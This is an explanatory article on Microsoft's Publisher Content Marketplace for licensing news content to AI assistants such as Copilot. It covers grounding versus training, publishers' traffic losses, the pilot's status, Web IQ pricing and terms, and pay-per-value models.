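# Microsoft's Publisher Content Marketplace for licensing news content to AI

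## How AI assistants use news, and why publishers ask to be paid

The Publisher Content Marketplace (PCM), which Microsoft announced on 3 February 2026, is a system for licensing publishers' content to AI products, with payment tied to use. The first buyer is Copilot, Microsoft's AI assistant, and the sellers include the Associated Press news agency, the magazine groups Condé Nast and People Inc., and Vox Media. Under the plan in Microsoft's *Building Toward a Sustainable Content Economy for the Agentic Web* (2026), publishers set the terms, and companies or developers making AI products license material "for specific grounding scenarios".

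Grounding means fetching documents when someone asks a question and giving them to the AI model to base its answer on. Training happens before a model's release and adjusts its internal parameters using large amounts of text. Microsoft does not mention training in its announcement.

### One question, step by step

Suppose a Copilot user asks whether the river bridge in their town is still shut, and why. The model behind Copilot finished training months ago and has no information about the closure. The only full account is an article in the local paper.

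Microsoft says Copilot first looks in the user's message for terms on which web information would improve the response. According to *Explaining grounding* (Rijo, 2026), Google's equivalent used to score each prompt between 0 and 1 for how much fresh web data would help, then compare the score with a threshold, which was 0.3 unless the developer changed it. A question about the price of a cryptocurrency scored high, while one about the chemical formula of water scored low. A question about a bridge closure would presumably have scored high too.

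Copilot then writes a search query of a few words, perhaps the name of the town and "bridge closure", and sends it to Bing, Microsoft's search engine. It sends the user's full message only if the message is very short, as in Microsoft's example, "New York City weather". Copilot Studio, Microsoft's tool for building custom assistants, also adds details such as place and time from earlier in the conversation, according to Microsoft's *Use public websites to improve generative answers*.

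Bing looks the query up in its index, an organised store of pages that its crawlers (programs that fetch web pages automatically) collected earlier. So Microsoft copied the newspaper's article before anyone asked about the bridge. The payment schemes below depend on the distinction between copying an article and using it in an answer.

A grounding system returns pieces of text instead of the list of links an ordinary search would return. Neowin's *Microsoft introduces Web IQ, a Bing-powered search system built for AI agents* reports that Web IQ, a set of tools Microsoft announced at its 2026 Build conference, supplies AI applications with relevant passages and structured evidence from Bing's index. The model uses the question and the passages to write its answer. For harder questions, the system can search again with new queries and retrieve more passages. Microsoft's *Evolving role of the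 index* describes declining to answer as a valid outcome when the evidence is missing, stale or contradictory.

The last step is citation. A Copilot answer that drew on the web has a Sources button below it, which opens the exact query and the list of sources. Citations from Google's Gemini models are more detailed, giving each source's address and title and marking where the generated text it supports starts and ends. Such records link a particular article to a particular answer, and nobody could pay by use without some link of this kind.

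### Why training needs a separate licence

Training leaves no comparable record. If a developer had trained a model on the bridge article, the article would have shifted the parameters very slightly, along with an enormous quantity of other writing, and nobody could readily identify its share in any later answer. Rijo describes knowledge stored this way as static, undated and impossible to audit. In 2020, Patrick Lewis and eleven colleagues, from Facebook's AI research arm and two universities, joined a language model to a searchable index of 21 million Wikipedia passages. They wanted to address three faults in models that rely on training alone: the models need retraining to gain new knowledge, give no sources for their outputs, and make things up.

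Grounding supplements what a model learned in training. Microsoft's *What information does Copilot use to answer my prompt* says that Copilot "doesn't rely on its general training alone". A single answer can therefore draw on both training and grounding, and a publisher's work may have entered it through either.

Training and grounding still call for different licensing terms. A developer needs training text once, in bulk, and what the model learned from it remains after the licence expires. Grounding requires repeated access to articles, so the publisher can count the uses, charge for them and withdraw access. A report on a closed bridge is worth most for grounding in the week of the closure, while a twenty-year-old archive may be as useful for training as this morning's edition. A publisher could therefore reasonably license its articles for one use and not the other.

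Buyers also treat training and use in answers as separate rights. In June 2026 Google was seeking broader permissions from publishers, including permission to train its models, according to MediaPost's *Google Looks To Reportedly Broaden Publisher Licensing Deals* (2026). Rob Kelly, who hosts the podcast Media & the Machine and keeps a list of 99 AI licensing deals, thinks the market is moving towards licensing content for use in answers. By his count, reported in The Media Copilot's *What 99 AI licensing deals reveal about the future of publishing* (2026), the vast majority of deals announced in 2024 included training, while training is now the emphasis in roughly 40 to 50 per cent. Because a deal can include training without emphasising it, the direction of the change is more certain than its size.

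### The visit that paid for the article

Before AI assistants, the person asking about the bridge would have used a search engine, clicked on the local paper's link and read the article on the paper's site, next to its advertisements and subscription offer. The paper let search engines copy its pages for free, without a contract, because this brought it readers. Microsoft's announcement calls this arrangement an "implicit value exchange". Visits from search became the dominant driver of publishers' revenue around the turn of the century, according to Brookings' *Same gatekeepers, new tollbooths in the AI content licensing market* (2026).

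When an AI assistant answers a question using a news story, the user has much less reason to visit the publisher's site, even though the answer links to it. Someone who learns from the assistant that a bridge reopens on Monday needs to open the article only to verify the answer. The newspaper has paid a reporter to find this out but has not gained a reader. *Evolving role of the index*, by Microsoft engineers, explains that a search index ranks pages so that a person can choose which to visit, whereas a grounding index supplies facts that can support an answer.

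Most of the evidence on lost visits comes from Chartbeat, which measures traffic for thousands of publishers' websites. *Publishers test AI search strategies as Google referrals fall 40%* (Abu-Fadel, 2026) reports that Google Search referrals to hundreds of publishers fell 40 per cent between July 2025 and July 2026, a decline twice as steep as in the year before. Chatbots send few readers in return, accounting for under 1 per cent of publishers' page views even after visits from ChatGPT had more than tripled during 2025, according to Axios' *Small publishers hit hardest by search traffic declines* (2026).

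How much this has hurt publishers overall is harder to establish. Search supplied 21 per cent of North American publishers' page views in the third quarter of 2025 and 12 per cent a year later, yet total traffic held up, according to *Search drops to 12% of North American publisher pageviews, Chartbeat finds* (Rijo, 2026). *Search Share Fell To 12% For North American Publishers* (Southern, 2026) cautions that a share can shrink simply because other sources grow. Direct visits and clicks within publishers' own sites did increase, according to *Google Search Decline Steepened To 40% YoY For Publishers* (Southern, 2026). However, *Link economy breaks as AI reshapes web traffic* (Flynn and Fischer, 2026) reports that visits to the top US news sites fell from about 68 million in November 2024 to 47.6 million in August 2026. November 2024 was the month of a presidential election, so almost any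 later month looks poor by comparison.

The evidence supports a fall in visits from Google, but not a general collapse in readership. These figures also don't separate the effect of AI answers from other causes of changes in search traffic. Two publishers that helped Microsoft design PCM have reported large losses. Business Insider's search traffic fell 55 per cent between April 2022 and April 2025, and the company cut 21 per cent of its staff, according to UCLA Anderson Review. Vox Media began selling parts of its business in May 2026, and the stated cause was the "decimation of search traffic". The Business Insider figure covers a period that began before ChatGPT existed, so AI may account for only part of the loss.

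### What the open web does not supply

Suppose the local paper has put its bridge article behind a paywall. Copilot's ordinary web search covers publicly available information, so it may find only a two-line notice from the council, or last year's notice about a different repair. Microsoft acknowledges in its help pages that Copilot may give a more general answer when it can't reach relevant sources, and can give an outdated one when it draws on an old page. Outdated pages are a bigger problem in grounded answers than in lists of search results, because the reader is given the outdated fact as the answer instead of just wasting a click.

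Microsoft argues in its announcement that it should buy what it calls premium content, meaning material not freely available on the open web, because much authoritative writing sits behind paywalls or in specialised archives. It gives the example of a person asking whether two medicines interact. Unlike fresh news, archives are useful for questions about the past. If a user asks how often a bridge has failed inspection since the 1980s, the answer may exist only in a newspaper's back issues.

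By the same reasoning, publishers cannot charge much for facts that anyone can supply. Axios' *Microsoft wants to build the infrastructure behind the AI internet* (2026) contrasts premium information, such as news, health information, map data and product catalogues, with facts like the time of sunset. Much daily news falls between the two, because once several outlets have reported an event, an assistant needs only one of them.

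### Flat fees, crawls and uses

Publishers and AI companies have tried three ways of setting payments. In a flat-fee deal, the AI company pays an agreed sum however much content it uses. Jon Roberts, chief innovation officer of People Inc., has called his company's agreement with Meta an "all-you-can-eat" deal, according to Davies (2026), in *Condé Nast strikes AI licensing deal with Meta*. Under pay per crawl, the publisher earns a payment each time a bot fetches a page, whether or not the page is then used. Under pay per use, the publisher earns only when its content contributes to an answer. PCM is a form of pay per use, though Microsoft describes paying for "delivered value", which is a stricter test than use.

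The payment model determines who carries the risk. If ten thousand people ask about the bridge, a flat fee brings the local paper nothing extra. Pay per crawl might bring it a single payment, for the one visit in which a crawler stored the article in an index. Pay per use would bring ten thousand payments, but it would bring none if nobody asked. Media and the Machine's *The 7 Deal Points of AI Content Licensing Agreements* notes that most deals combine a fixed sum with a variable part that depends on use.

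In *AI answers run on a library nobody is paying for*, Pachal (2026) sees momentum shifting from paying for crawls to paying for uses, and cites one reason buyers would welcome the change. The company AirOps examined more than 548,000 pages and found that only about 15 per cent of what ChatGPT retrieves reaches its final answers. At that ratio, a publisher paid only for pages used would need a rate nearly seven times as high to earn the same as one paid for every page retrieved.

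Pachal objects that the other 85 per cent still has value. A study of 1.4 million prompts by the search-data company Ahrefs found that ChatGPT relies heavily on the discussion site Reddit to understand a topic but rarely credits it. A page that doesn't help with one question may also be the best source for the next. The developer of an application that answers a single question wants to pay only for the content it used, while the owner of an index benefits from having all the content available. Microsoft is in both positions because it runs Copilot and, according to its own *Elevating the Role of Grounding on the AI Web*, supplies grounding to nearly every major AI assistant.

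### The flat-fee years and the autumn of 2026

The first deals paid flat fees, mostly to large publishers. The Reuters Institute lists the Associated Press, Germany's Axel Springer, Spain's Prisa Media and France's Le Monde among those that struck individual deals. The New York Times sued OpenAI at the end of 2023, but a few months later News Corp, owner of The Wall Street Journal, signed with OpenAI for $250 million over five years. That is modest beside a media group's revenue, but Kelly points out that nearly all of it is profit. Hearst then signed with OpenAI too, in a deal Digiday reported when publishers were already comparing the offers to their old dealings with Facebook. In 2025 The New York Times licensed content to Amazon, which EMARKETER's *Publishers pivot from ads to AI licensing and subscriptions* interpreted as a sign of advertising's retreat. That December, Meta signed seven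 multi-year agreements with publishers including CNN, Fox News, People Inc. and USA Today.

By autumn 2026 many publishers believed that AI companies had stopped offering them deals. One publishing executive said at a Digiday event in London on 13 October that talks with AI companies had all but stopped, and Katya Gorchinskaya, a media consultant who maintains a database of AI projects in newsrooms, considers the market for deals with model makers effectively closed (both quoted by Pachal). *Traffic is rented, relationships are the freehold* (Wilson-Beales, 2026), a November write-up of another London forum, reports that the opening session concluded that licensing had not brought in significant revenue. *AI licensing isn't a life raft for the publishing industry* (AdNews, 2026) reports that Scott Purcell, co-founder of the independent Australian publisher Man of Many, argued in August that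 News Corp's contract misleads the rest of the industry because it is an exception.

Yet AI companies kept signing deals. *Who's suing AI and who's signing latest* (Tobitt, 2026), published on 2 November, lists new agreements between Google and both CNN and the British newspaper group Reach, and between OpenAI and India's two largest newspaper groups, reportedly worth about $5 million and $3 million a year. Davies reported on 30 November that Condé Nast had signed a multi-year deal with Meta. The pessimism in London is based on a few remarks, some of them anonymous, and nobody there gave a count of deals by quarter. AI companies are probably still paying national brands and the leading groups in markets where they want local coverage, while few other publishers hear back. According to Kelly, mid-sized publishers are squeezed because big publishers have lawyers and small ones mostly want readers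 to discover them, but those in between have neither advantage.

Negotiation is part of the obstacle. A hundred publishers and twenty AI builders would need two thousand contracts for each publisher to have one with each builder, but only a hundred and twenty if they all joined one marketplace on standard terms. Microsoft says one purpose of PCM is to avoid such "pairwise agreements."

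## What Microsoft announced and how far the marketplace has got

Microsoft's plan grew out of the slow negotiations of 2025. Nikhil Kolar, a vice president at Microsoft AI, recalls in an early February 2026 interview with Digiday (*Nikhil Kolar, vp Microsoft AI scales its ‘click-to-sign’ publisher AI content marketplace*) that the companies behind AI answer services were each negotiating with publishers, sometimes for months and with little trust.

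### From Monaco to the February post

Axios first reported Microsoft's plan in September 2025. According to The Decoder's summary of that report, *Microsoft reportedly plans AI content marketplace for select publishers*, Microsoft had presented PCM to a group of US publishers in Monaco the week before. One slide read, "You deserve to be paid on the quality of your IP" (intellectual property). Microsoft was planning a pilot, with no confirmed start date, and other publishers and AI companies might join later. According to Windows Central, the Monaco meeting was invitation-only, and the publishers who attended were to be the first sellers.

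On the slide, Microsoft promised to pay for quality, but in February it offered to pay for "delivered value", which is slightly different. A local paper's investigation into how the town's bridge was built might be the best thing the paper published all year, but it would deliver no value in Microsoft's sense if nobody asked Copilot about the bridge.

Before the February announcement, Microsoft and the first publishers had to get the system working. Kolar told Digiday that they needed to bring articles into Microsoft's system, pass them to the consumer and workplace versions of Copilot, and tell publishers how Copilot used them. Publishers also needed a way to remove material they had no right to resell from the articles they supplied, such as a photograph that a newspaper may have only licensed. The two sides also worked on a common contract, which was unfinished when Kolar spoke.

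Microsoft published its own announcement on 3 February 2026, in a post by Tim Frank, its corporate vice president for AI monetization. It named seven US companies, "among others", that had helped design PCM. Publishers Weekly noted that none of the seven was a book publisher. Frank wrote that publishers would join voluntarily and keep their editorial independence and ownership of their content.

Frank also invited more buyers and sellers to come forward, provided they were "values-aligned partners", which the post describes as those who share the principle that the AI web should respect quality content. Frank did not explain how Microsoft would judge this. PCM is meant for publishers of all sizes, but Microsoft has kept some say over who takes part.

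On 21 April, Axios reported that more publishers, brands and partners were signing on, but did not name them. By then Frank was presenting PCM as one part of a larger plan to supply infrastructure for AI agents, programs that carry out tasks for a user, such as shopping. The same day, Microsoft announced support for the Universal Commerce Protocol, an open standard for AI-driven shopping that Google developed with Shopify and other companies. Frank expected PCM to become "a very high-volume marketplace in the future", which suggests volumes were still modest in April.

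### A pilot that outlets reported as a launch

Outlets differed in how they described Microsoft's 3 February announcement. Publishers Weekly wrote that Microsoft had announced the launch of PCM. UNB's *Microsoft unveils AI Content Marketplace* was more accurate in saying that Microsoft had "launched a pilot platform". Search Engine Roundtable's *Microsoft Publisher Content Marketplace* (2026), published the next day, called the news an expansion and described PCM as "an early-stage initiative". That phrase is not in the current text of Microsoft's post, so it may come from an earlier version or another Microsoft page.

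Microsoft's wording contributed to the confusion. Frank wrote that "we are introducing" PCM, which sounds like a launch, and mentioned "this stage of the pilot" only towards the end of the post. Kolar was clearer that the launch was still to come, warning in a description of the pricing experiments that "what we launch may not be what we end up with".

Microsoft had negotiated individually with each publisher in the pilot. It had not yet finalized the standard agreement that later publishers would sign or chosen a pricing model. A publisher that wanted to sell its articles could fill in a form to express interest.

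PCM was nevertheless more than a proposal, because Copilot was already grounding some answers in licensed articles, in what Microsoft called a "focused set of scenarios". It had content and a buyer, but it lacked the standard terms that would let buyers and sellers trade without an existing relationship.

Axios reported in April that Microsoft "rolled out the PCM to publishers", with Copilot as the first platform providing demand. This could mean a wider pilot or a general opening, and Axios gave no launch date. The safest description of PCM in April is a working pilot that was adding publishers.

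### How grounding became "training"

A more serious error in the coverage concerns what AI companies would be buying. On 24 September 2025, within days of the Monaco meeting, Jackson (2025) relayed the Axios report in *Microsoft to Launch Marketplace for Publishers to Sell Content to AI Companies*, writing that publishers would sell content "for use in chatbot training" and that the first group could license it to train Copilot. When Axios recalled its report in April 2026, it mentioned only paying publishers for content used by AI products, so "training" may have been added in the retelling.

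After Microsoft's post, news coverage made the same error and misdescribed details from the post. Frank wrote that PCM gives AI systems "scaled access to premium content". UNB wrote that developers get "scaled access to authorised training data", and described the usage reports as insights into how AI companies use the content for training. The Bridge Chronicle's *Microsoft Launches Pilot AI Content Marketplace* attributes to Microsoft a test result about "training Copilot on licensed premium content". Frank described experiments in which Microsoft supplied licensed articles to Copilot for specific responses, and did not describe retraining the model.

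Frank's post refers loosely to licensing content "into AI products" and to content that "improves their products", which could mislead a hurried reader. Most of the well-known licensing deals of 2024 included AI training, so a reporter might easily have assumed that this one did too.

But the rest of the plan makes little sense as a sale of training data. Reports on use and payment for delivered value both depend on linking an article to an answer, and training leaves no such link. Licensing by scenario would be just as hard to apply to training. A company could fetch a medical publisher's articles only when users ask about medicines, but if it trained a model on those articles, it could not easily limit the model to using what it had learned for those questions.

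A publisher that relied on UNB's report might refuse to join PCM, believing that joining meant handing over its archive permanently.

The announcement does not prove that every PCM contract forbids training. Microsoft negotiated the pilot contracts separately, so their terms may differ, and Kolar said that it had asked publishers which usage rights they would be comfortable granting. The announcement also does not identify which articles developers used to train the models behind Copilot. Developers may have trained a model on a publisher's work before that publisher joined PCM, either under another licence or using pages collected from the open web.

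### Yahoo and other buyers

Microsoft runs the marketplace and also owns Copilot, its first buyer. As long as Copilot is the only buyer, a publisher can't use PCM to get a competing offer and is in much the same position as if it had a pay-per-use contract with Microsoft. The promised advantage, reaching many AI builders through one agreement, depends on other buyers joining.

Yahoo is the only outside buyer that Microsoft named in February, and Microsoft executives described its position differently. Frank wrote that Microsoft was "beginning to onboard demand partners" (its term for buyers), "including Yahoo". Kolar told Digiday that Yahoo had said a couple of days earlier it "may be" a demand partner.

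These statements are compatible if onboarding includes the technical and commercial work that comes before a purchase. Kolar's wording is more cautious, and neither executive claimed that Yahoo had paid for any content. On the February evidence, Yahoo was a prospective buyer. Axios's April article doesn't mention Yahoo. It describes Copilot as the "first" platform providing demand, which leaves open whether there was a second buyer.

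Axios reported that Microsoft was in "active conversations" with other AI platforms about joining the marketplace, but it did not name them or indicate how close they were to agreement. The talks show that Microsoft was looking for buyers, but not that it had found any.

Kolar wants the marketplace to sell to anyone building an AI agent, not just the large platforms. That includes developers who don't use Azure, Microsoft's cloud computing service. Kolar also wants it to offer content from any useful source, beyond newspapers and magazines.

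Kolar planned to do this in stages, starting with Copilot and a few publishers, then adding more publishers, and then more buyers. This caution was because "the equilibrium of the marketplace changes" with each new participant. Suppose two more local papers start selling reports on the bridge closure. A buyer that needs only one report now has a choice, so the first paper may earn less. If a travel company that needs reliable information about closed roads joins as a buyer, all three papers may earn more. A price that worked for Copilot and seven publishers could be wrong for a larger group.

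The variety of buyers adds to the difficulty. A small developer and a company with a popular assistant earn very different amounts from an answer, so they can afford to pay different amounts for the article it draws on. Kolar called complexity the biggest obstacle to growth and said expansion would "take a bit of time".

### Publishers outside the United States

All seven publishers that Microsoft named in February are American companies. Kolar said Microsoft was starting to talk to European publishers, whose contracts might need to be slightly different. It was asking them whether they would take part and help with the design, as the US publishers had. It had also spoken to the IAB Tech Lab, which develops technical standards for online advertising, and to similar groups.

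The negotiations were at an early stage. Kolar named no European publisher and gave no date for a European version of PCM. Axios reported in April that more publishers were signing on but did not say where they were based, so its report doesn't show whether the European talks had succeeded.

The Decoder reports that Microsoft was already working on Copilot with at least two European-linked news companies, Reuters and Germany's Axel Springer, before it presented PCM in Monaco. Those partnerships show that Copilot could obtain European journalism without PCM, so they are not evidence that the marketplace had reached Europe.

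### Web IQ, Microsoft's grounding service for developers

While developing PCM, Microsoft began selling grounding to outside developers through Web IQ. Developers can use the passages Web IQ returns with any AI model.

Web IQ finds those passages differently from an older search engine. Microsoft says the first stage searches by meaning, using embeddings, which are lists of numbers that place texts with similar meanings close together. A search for "is the bridge shut" can therefore find a passage stating that "the crossing remains closed to traffic", although they share no important words. Later stages compare finer details where these matter, which could help exclude a report about a bridge in another town.

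Web IQ went on general sale less than six months after its introduction. When Microsoft introduced it at the Build conference, developers could only express interest, and the price and date of general availability were unclear, according to Search Engine Journal's *Microsoft Web IQ Gives AI Agents Bing Grounding APIs*. By 17 June, selected Azure customers had access and others could join a waiting list, according to Microsoft's *Building a new AI economy that creates value for everyone* (2026). Nasdaq, an early customer, was adding Web IQ to Boardvantage, its software for company boards.

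On 17 November, Microsoft's *What's new with Web IQ* (2026) announced that the service was available to all Azure customers, at lower prices. It is open to individuals and businesses of any size everywhere except China, although Microsoft may restrict access based on a customer's intended use and account history.

Customers pay by the call, meaning each request that their program sends:

| Type of request | Price per 1,000 calls |
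|---|---|
| Browse | $1 |
| Search of web pages, news, images, videos or places | $7 |
| Auto, which chooses among several kinds of source | $8 |
| Auto Advanced, which checks the evidence and searches again if it finds gaps | $9 |

If an assistant sent ten thousand questions about the bridge through Auto, one call each, its developer would pay Microsoft $80, or 0.8 cents a question. That covers only retrieval, so the developer would also have to pay for the model that writes the answers. A publisher's share can't be worked out from these charges, and Microsoft's standard price list has no separate rate for premium articles. If Microsoft paid publishers out of the standard charge, it would lose money on any Auto request for which it paid the local paper more than 0.8 cents. Microsoft could avoid that limit by charging more for premium content, and it says some customers may have their own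 commercial terms.

Microsoft offers publishers control over the use of their pages on the open web, but its product page doesn't mention payment. Microsoft says there that Web IQ respects robots.txt, the file that tells crawlers which pages on a website to leave alone, and that site owners can set separate preferences for grounding. PPC Land reports that Microsoft is also working with the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops internet standards, on common rules for the AI era.

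Web IQ has two routes to content beyond the open web. One, bring-your-own-license, is for customers that already have an agreement with a publisher. For example, a bank might pay a financial publisher for access to its archive and want its internal assistant to use the articles. The bank keeps its contract, and the publisher authorises Microsoft to deliver the content through Web IQ. When an employee asks a question, Web IQ ranks passages from the archive and the web together and returns them in a single response.

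Microsoft is starting with long-form text that has web addresses, and customers must submit a form so that Microsoft can review their source and licence. The option makes an existing licence easier to use, but customers can't buy a new one through it. In the example, the publisher would earn whatever its contract with the bank provides, and more only if easier delivery led the bank to renew or expand the contract.

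The other route looks more like a marketplace. In its November post, Microsoft says that a feature called Premium Content lets developers add material from "our catalogue of premium publishers" to their results. This could give ordinary Azure customers access to journalism that is not on the open web. But Premium Content is missing from the post's table of generally available and preview features, so the table does not show how widely developers can use it.

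This catalogue may come from PCM, since both offer premium publishers' content for grounding and include a bring-your-own-license option. In February, Kolar described that option as part of PCM and said that developers would be able to use the marketplace's content on Azure.

The overlap makes a shared supply of articles plausible, perhaps even likely, but Microsoft did not name PCM in its June post about Web IQ, on the Web IQ product page, or in the November post's short description of Premium Content. The catalogue could draw on other agreements, such as Microsoft's partnerships with Reuters and Axel Springer, if their terms allow it. These documents therefore don't establish a shared supply, and the opening of Web IQ in November should not count as the launch of PCM.

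For the same reason, a company that uses Web IQ does not necessarily buy content through PCM. Microsoft says Web IQ supplies ChatGPT as well as Copilot. That makes OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, a customer for Microsoft's web search, but it does not show that OpenAI buys articles through PCM.

### The position on 5 December 2026

Web IQ was on general sale. The latest dated evidence on PCM is from February and April, so the marketplace may have changed since.

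| Part of the plan | Last established position | Date and source |
|---|---|---|
| Web IQ | Live for Azure customers outside China | November 2026, Microsoft |
| Copilot's use of PCM content | Operating within the pilot | February 2026, Microsoft |
| More publishers | Signing on, names undisclosed | April 2026, Axios |
| Yahoo as a buyer | In preparation, with no confirmed purchase | February 2026, Microsoft and Digiday |
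| Other AI platforms as buyers | In talks, names undisclosed | April 2026, Axios |
| European publishers | Talks beginning | February 2026, Digiday |
| Web IQ's premium catalogue | Announced, with no established link to PCM | November 2026, Microsoft |

Microsoft's announcement and the April Axios article give no date for a full launch. They also don't give the number of publishers that had joined, the number of articles Copilot had used or the amount of money paid.

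## How contracts, delivery, prices and reports work

Microsoft has outlined how an article passes through PCM. The publisher makes sure it can resell the article, delivers it and sets terms for its use. An AI builder then finds and licenses the article, an assistant uses it in an answer, and the publisher receives a payment and a report. The standard contract and price formula were still unsettled in February 2026.

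### Clearing and delivering the article

Suppose the local paper publishes an investigation into why the town's bridge failed an inspection. The page has a reporter's text, a freelancer's photograph, a map from a data company and some background from the Associated Press. The paper had permission to publish all of this, but the reporter's text may be the only part it can resell.

Photographs are easy to spot and remove, but agency text is harder because newspapers often mix it into their own stories. The Associated Press also sells through PCM, so a paper that left agency paragraphs in could be paid for another seller's work. The newsroom can label each part of a new article as it publishes. The archive could be the most expensive part to clear, because someone may have to look up old freelance contracts, if the paper still has them.

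Microsoft has not explained publicly how publishers deliver articles to PCM. Microsoft's *How to set up your MSN Partner Hub account* says that publishers connect a feed to deliver articles to MSN, its news portal. A feed is a file on the publisher's website that lists new articles in a format other companies' software can read. A feed would suit PCM too, since grounding needs corrections as promptly as new articles. If a newspaper changes a bridge's reopening date from Monday to Thursday and Copilot still has the old copy, Copilot could give drivers the wrong date.

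### The terms a publisher can set

Microsoft promises that publishers will define the licensing and usage terms, and MediaPost's *Microsoft AI Licensing Content Framework Gives Publishers Revenue Stream* adds that each publisher customises its own. Microsoft has not published the list of options, but Kolar told Digiday that the company had asked the pilot publishers which usage rights they would grant, which settings they wanted to control, and what "encumbrances" they would need to declare. An encumbrance is an existing claim or restriction, such as a freelancer's retained rights or an exclusive deal with another AI company.

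Microsoft's terms of use for Web IQ give an idea of how such limits work. They bind developers who buy grounding from Microsoft and are separate from PCM's contract, but they address many of the same concerns.

| What a publisher may want to limit | Web IQ's rule for its customers |
|---|---|
| Purpose | Grounding an answer to a single query for a single user, with no training |
| Quotation | No more than 200 characters from any one source, or fewer if the website's owner sets a lower limit |
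| Substitution | No summaries that are substantially the same as the source or that replace it |
| Credit | Attribution and a link, near the generated text |
| Storage | Source text only until the task ends; summaries in a user's chat history for up to 30 days |
| Pictures | No grounding on images or videos themselves, only on the text that describes them |

The limit on quotation protects publishers less than it seems to, because 200 characters, or about 35 words, is enough to say that a bridge will reopen on Monday after engineers replace two cracked beams. The rule against substitution is stricter but harder to apply, because it depends on what the reader wants. That sentence replaces the article for a driver who wants only the date, but an engineer who wants the inspection findings would still have to read the article.

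A publisher might also want limits that aren't in the table, such as keeping an investigation for its own subscribers for the first day, or licensing its articles to workplace assistants but not to free consumer ones. Outside PCM, publishers can use the Really Simple Licensing standard to attach machine-readable terms to their websites.

A publisher can limit what an assistant displays. In an individual deal from July 2026, Nine Entertainment, the Australian owner of The Sydney Morning Herald and The Age, agreed that Copilot could show headlines, snippets and summaries and direct users to Nine's sites for the full story, according to AdNews' *Nine closes AI content deal with Microsoft* (2026). The companies did not disclose the price.

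Frank was more explicit about training when discussing Web IQ in June than Microsoft was about PCM in February. Frank said the licences behind Web IQ cover only inference, the use of a finished model to answer questions. "None of these licenses are for model training," Frank said in The AI Economy's *Microsoft Rebuilt Search for a Customer That Can't Click*, and anyone who wants training material has to strike a separate deal. The licences Frank described may not include PCM's, but they show that Microsoft has obtained content on terms that exclude training.

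It is less clear how a publisher would withdraw an article. Search Engine Roundtable's summary of the announcement mentions "clear opt-in and opt-out controls", but Microsoft's current post promises only that participation is voluntary. The difference could matter a good deal to a newspaper that loses a libel case and needs the article out of use that day, since leaving the whole marketplace would be a clumsy way to remove it. Even a prompt withdrawal might not remove everything, because Web IQ's terms let customers keep AI-written summaries in their internal documents, as far as copyright law permits, with no 30-day limit.

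### From negotiated contracts to click-to-sign

Kolar expects publishers that join after the pilot to accept a standard contract online, because the marketplace couldn't grow if each one had to negotiate for three months. Kolar told Digiday that Microsoft once negotiated every MSN contract, then switched to a click-to-sign agreement, and had 18,000 brands on the site by February. The number of contracts is probably lower, because one company can own dozens of brands.

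Even with click-to-sign contracts, Microsoft might limit who can join PCM, particularly since it wants "values-aligned partners". The process might be similar to MSN's, in which applicants supply a profile, a feed and payout account details, and Microsoft vets them.

The MSN contract was easier to standardise in one respect. MSN partners receive a share of the revenue from advertisements that appear beside their full-length articles, according to Microsoft's *MSN monetization options for MSN Partners*. Each advertisement produces a definite sum, so the same percentage can work for a national newspaper and a gardening blog. A grounded answer often produces no revenue of its own. When someone at a company that pays a monthly subscription for Copilot asks a question, no part of the subscription belongs to that question. PCM's contract therefore has to define the value of an answer before publishers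 can receive a share of it.

A standard contract also conflicts somewhat with terms that each publisher customises. The most likely solution is a fixed text with a set of options, much as an online marketplace lets sellers choose where they deliver but not how disputes are handled. Kolar's remark about the "parameters" publishers would want to control suggests this approach. If Microsoft takes it, publishers would control only the terms that Microsoft makes adjustable.

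This may still be a good deal for a small publisher. A local paper with no licensing lawyer would get a contract that Condé Nast and the Associated Press had helped to shape. But large publishers don't always share a local paper's priorities. A well-known publisher might focus on how Copilot displays its brand, while the local paper might care more about a minimum payment. The seven publishers that Microsoft named also negotiated their own pilot contracts, so they may have terms that the standard version won't offer.

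There is no public sign that Microsoft had issued the standard contract by 5 December 2026. Kolar said in February that he hoped to have it in place but gave no date, and Microsoft's announcement still invites publishers to express interest rather than sign a contract. Nine's agreement doesn't prove the contract was issued, because Microsoft could have negotiated that agreement outside PCM. However, Microsoft may have begun offering the contract privately to the publishers that, according to Axios, were joining in April.

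### Publishers that already have a licence

Some of the larger publishers in the pilot had already sold licences to AI companies. Kolar did not want them to choose between those deals and PCM, so PCM, like Web IQ, has a bring-your-own-license option. For example, People Inc. could in principle use PCM to supply Meta under the two companies' existing deal, if Meta agreed to receive articles that way.

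The same article could then have several prices. A bank with a flat-fee deal might pay nothing extra when its assistant uses the bridge investigation, while a travel app that licensed it through the marketplace would pay for each use. The system has to identify which customer is requesting the article and apply the right agreement, or the publisher could charge the bank twice or give the travel app the article for free.

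Microsoft benefits as well, because buyers have more reason to connect to a marketplace that can deliver everything they have licensed. Kolar told Digiday the aim was a single place where a buyer can get all the content it wants. A large volume of articles passing through PCM would not show that the marketplace was creating new income for publishers, because some of the traffic might come from contracts they had already signed.

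### How a buyer finds and uses the article

PCM licenses content by scenario, so a company that makes an assistant for lorry drivers might license local news for questions about roads, and nothing else. The company would make that choice in advance, so when a driver asks about a bridge, the assistant still has to find the right article among the licensed ones.

The assistant can't judge whether the investigation answers the driver's question without looking at the text, but once it has the text, it already has what it would be buying. A marketplace can avoid this problem by keeping the articles itself. Its software compares the question with the full text, hands over only the relevant passages, and records the use. Web IQ does something close to this when it ranks licensed and public material together. Microsoft has not explained how PCM does it, or whether a buyer pays for passages that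 reach the model but don't affect the answer.

Publishers have to trust Microsoft with this step because how its software ranks articles affects who earns money. If two papers have covered the closure and the software puts one first, the other may earn nothing, however low its price. Microsoft has not disclosed whether price influences the ranking.

### Paying for demonstrated value

Digiday asked whether buyers paid by the query or by the token (a fragment of text that AI models process as a unit). Kolar answered that Microsoft was still working through the possible pricing models, but had begun with the principle "pay for demonstrated value". Kolar said a buyer would pay a lot more for an irreplaceable source that a user needs for an important decision than for the score of a game.

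An example with invented figures shows why the difference could be so large. Suppose the local paper has reported both last night's football result and the bridge investigation. An AI builder has estimated the value of an answer about each story, both with the paper's article and with the best free alternative.

| Invented example | Football score | Bridge investigation |
|---|---|---|
| Value of the answer with the paper's article | 2 cents | $2.00 |
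| Value with the best free alternative | 1.9 cents | $0.40 |
| Value the article adds | 0.1 cents | $1.60 |
| Payment, if the paper receives half the added value | 0.05 cents | $0.80 |

The score is useful to the user, but a dozen other outlets have it, so the paper's version adds almost nothing. Only the paper has the inspection findings, and a haulage firm planning six months of deliveries would get a much worse answer from the council's two-line notice. By this calculation, the investigation earns 1,600 times as much per use as the score.

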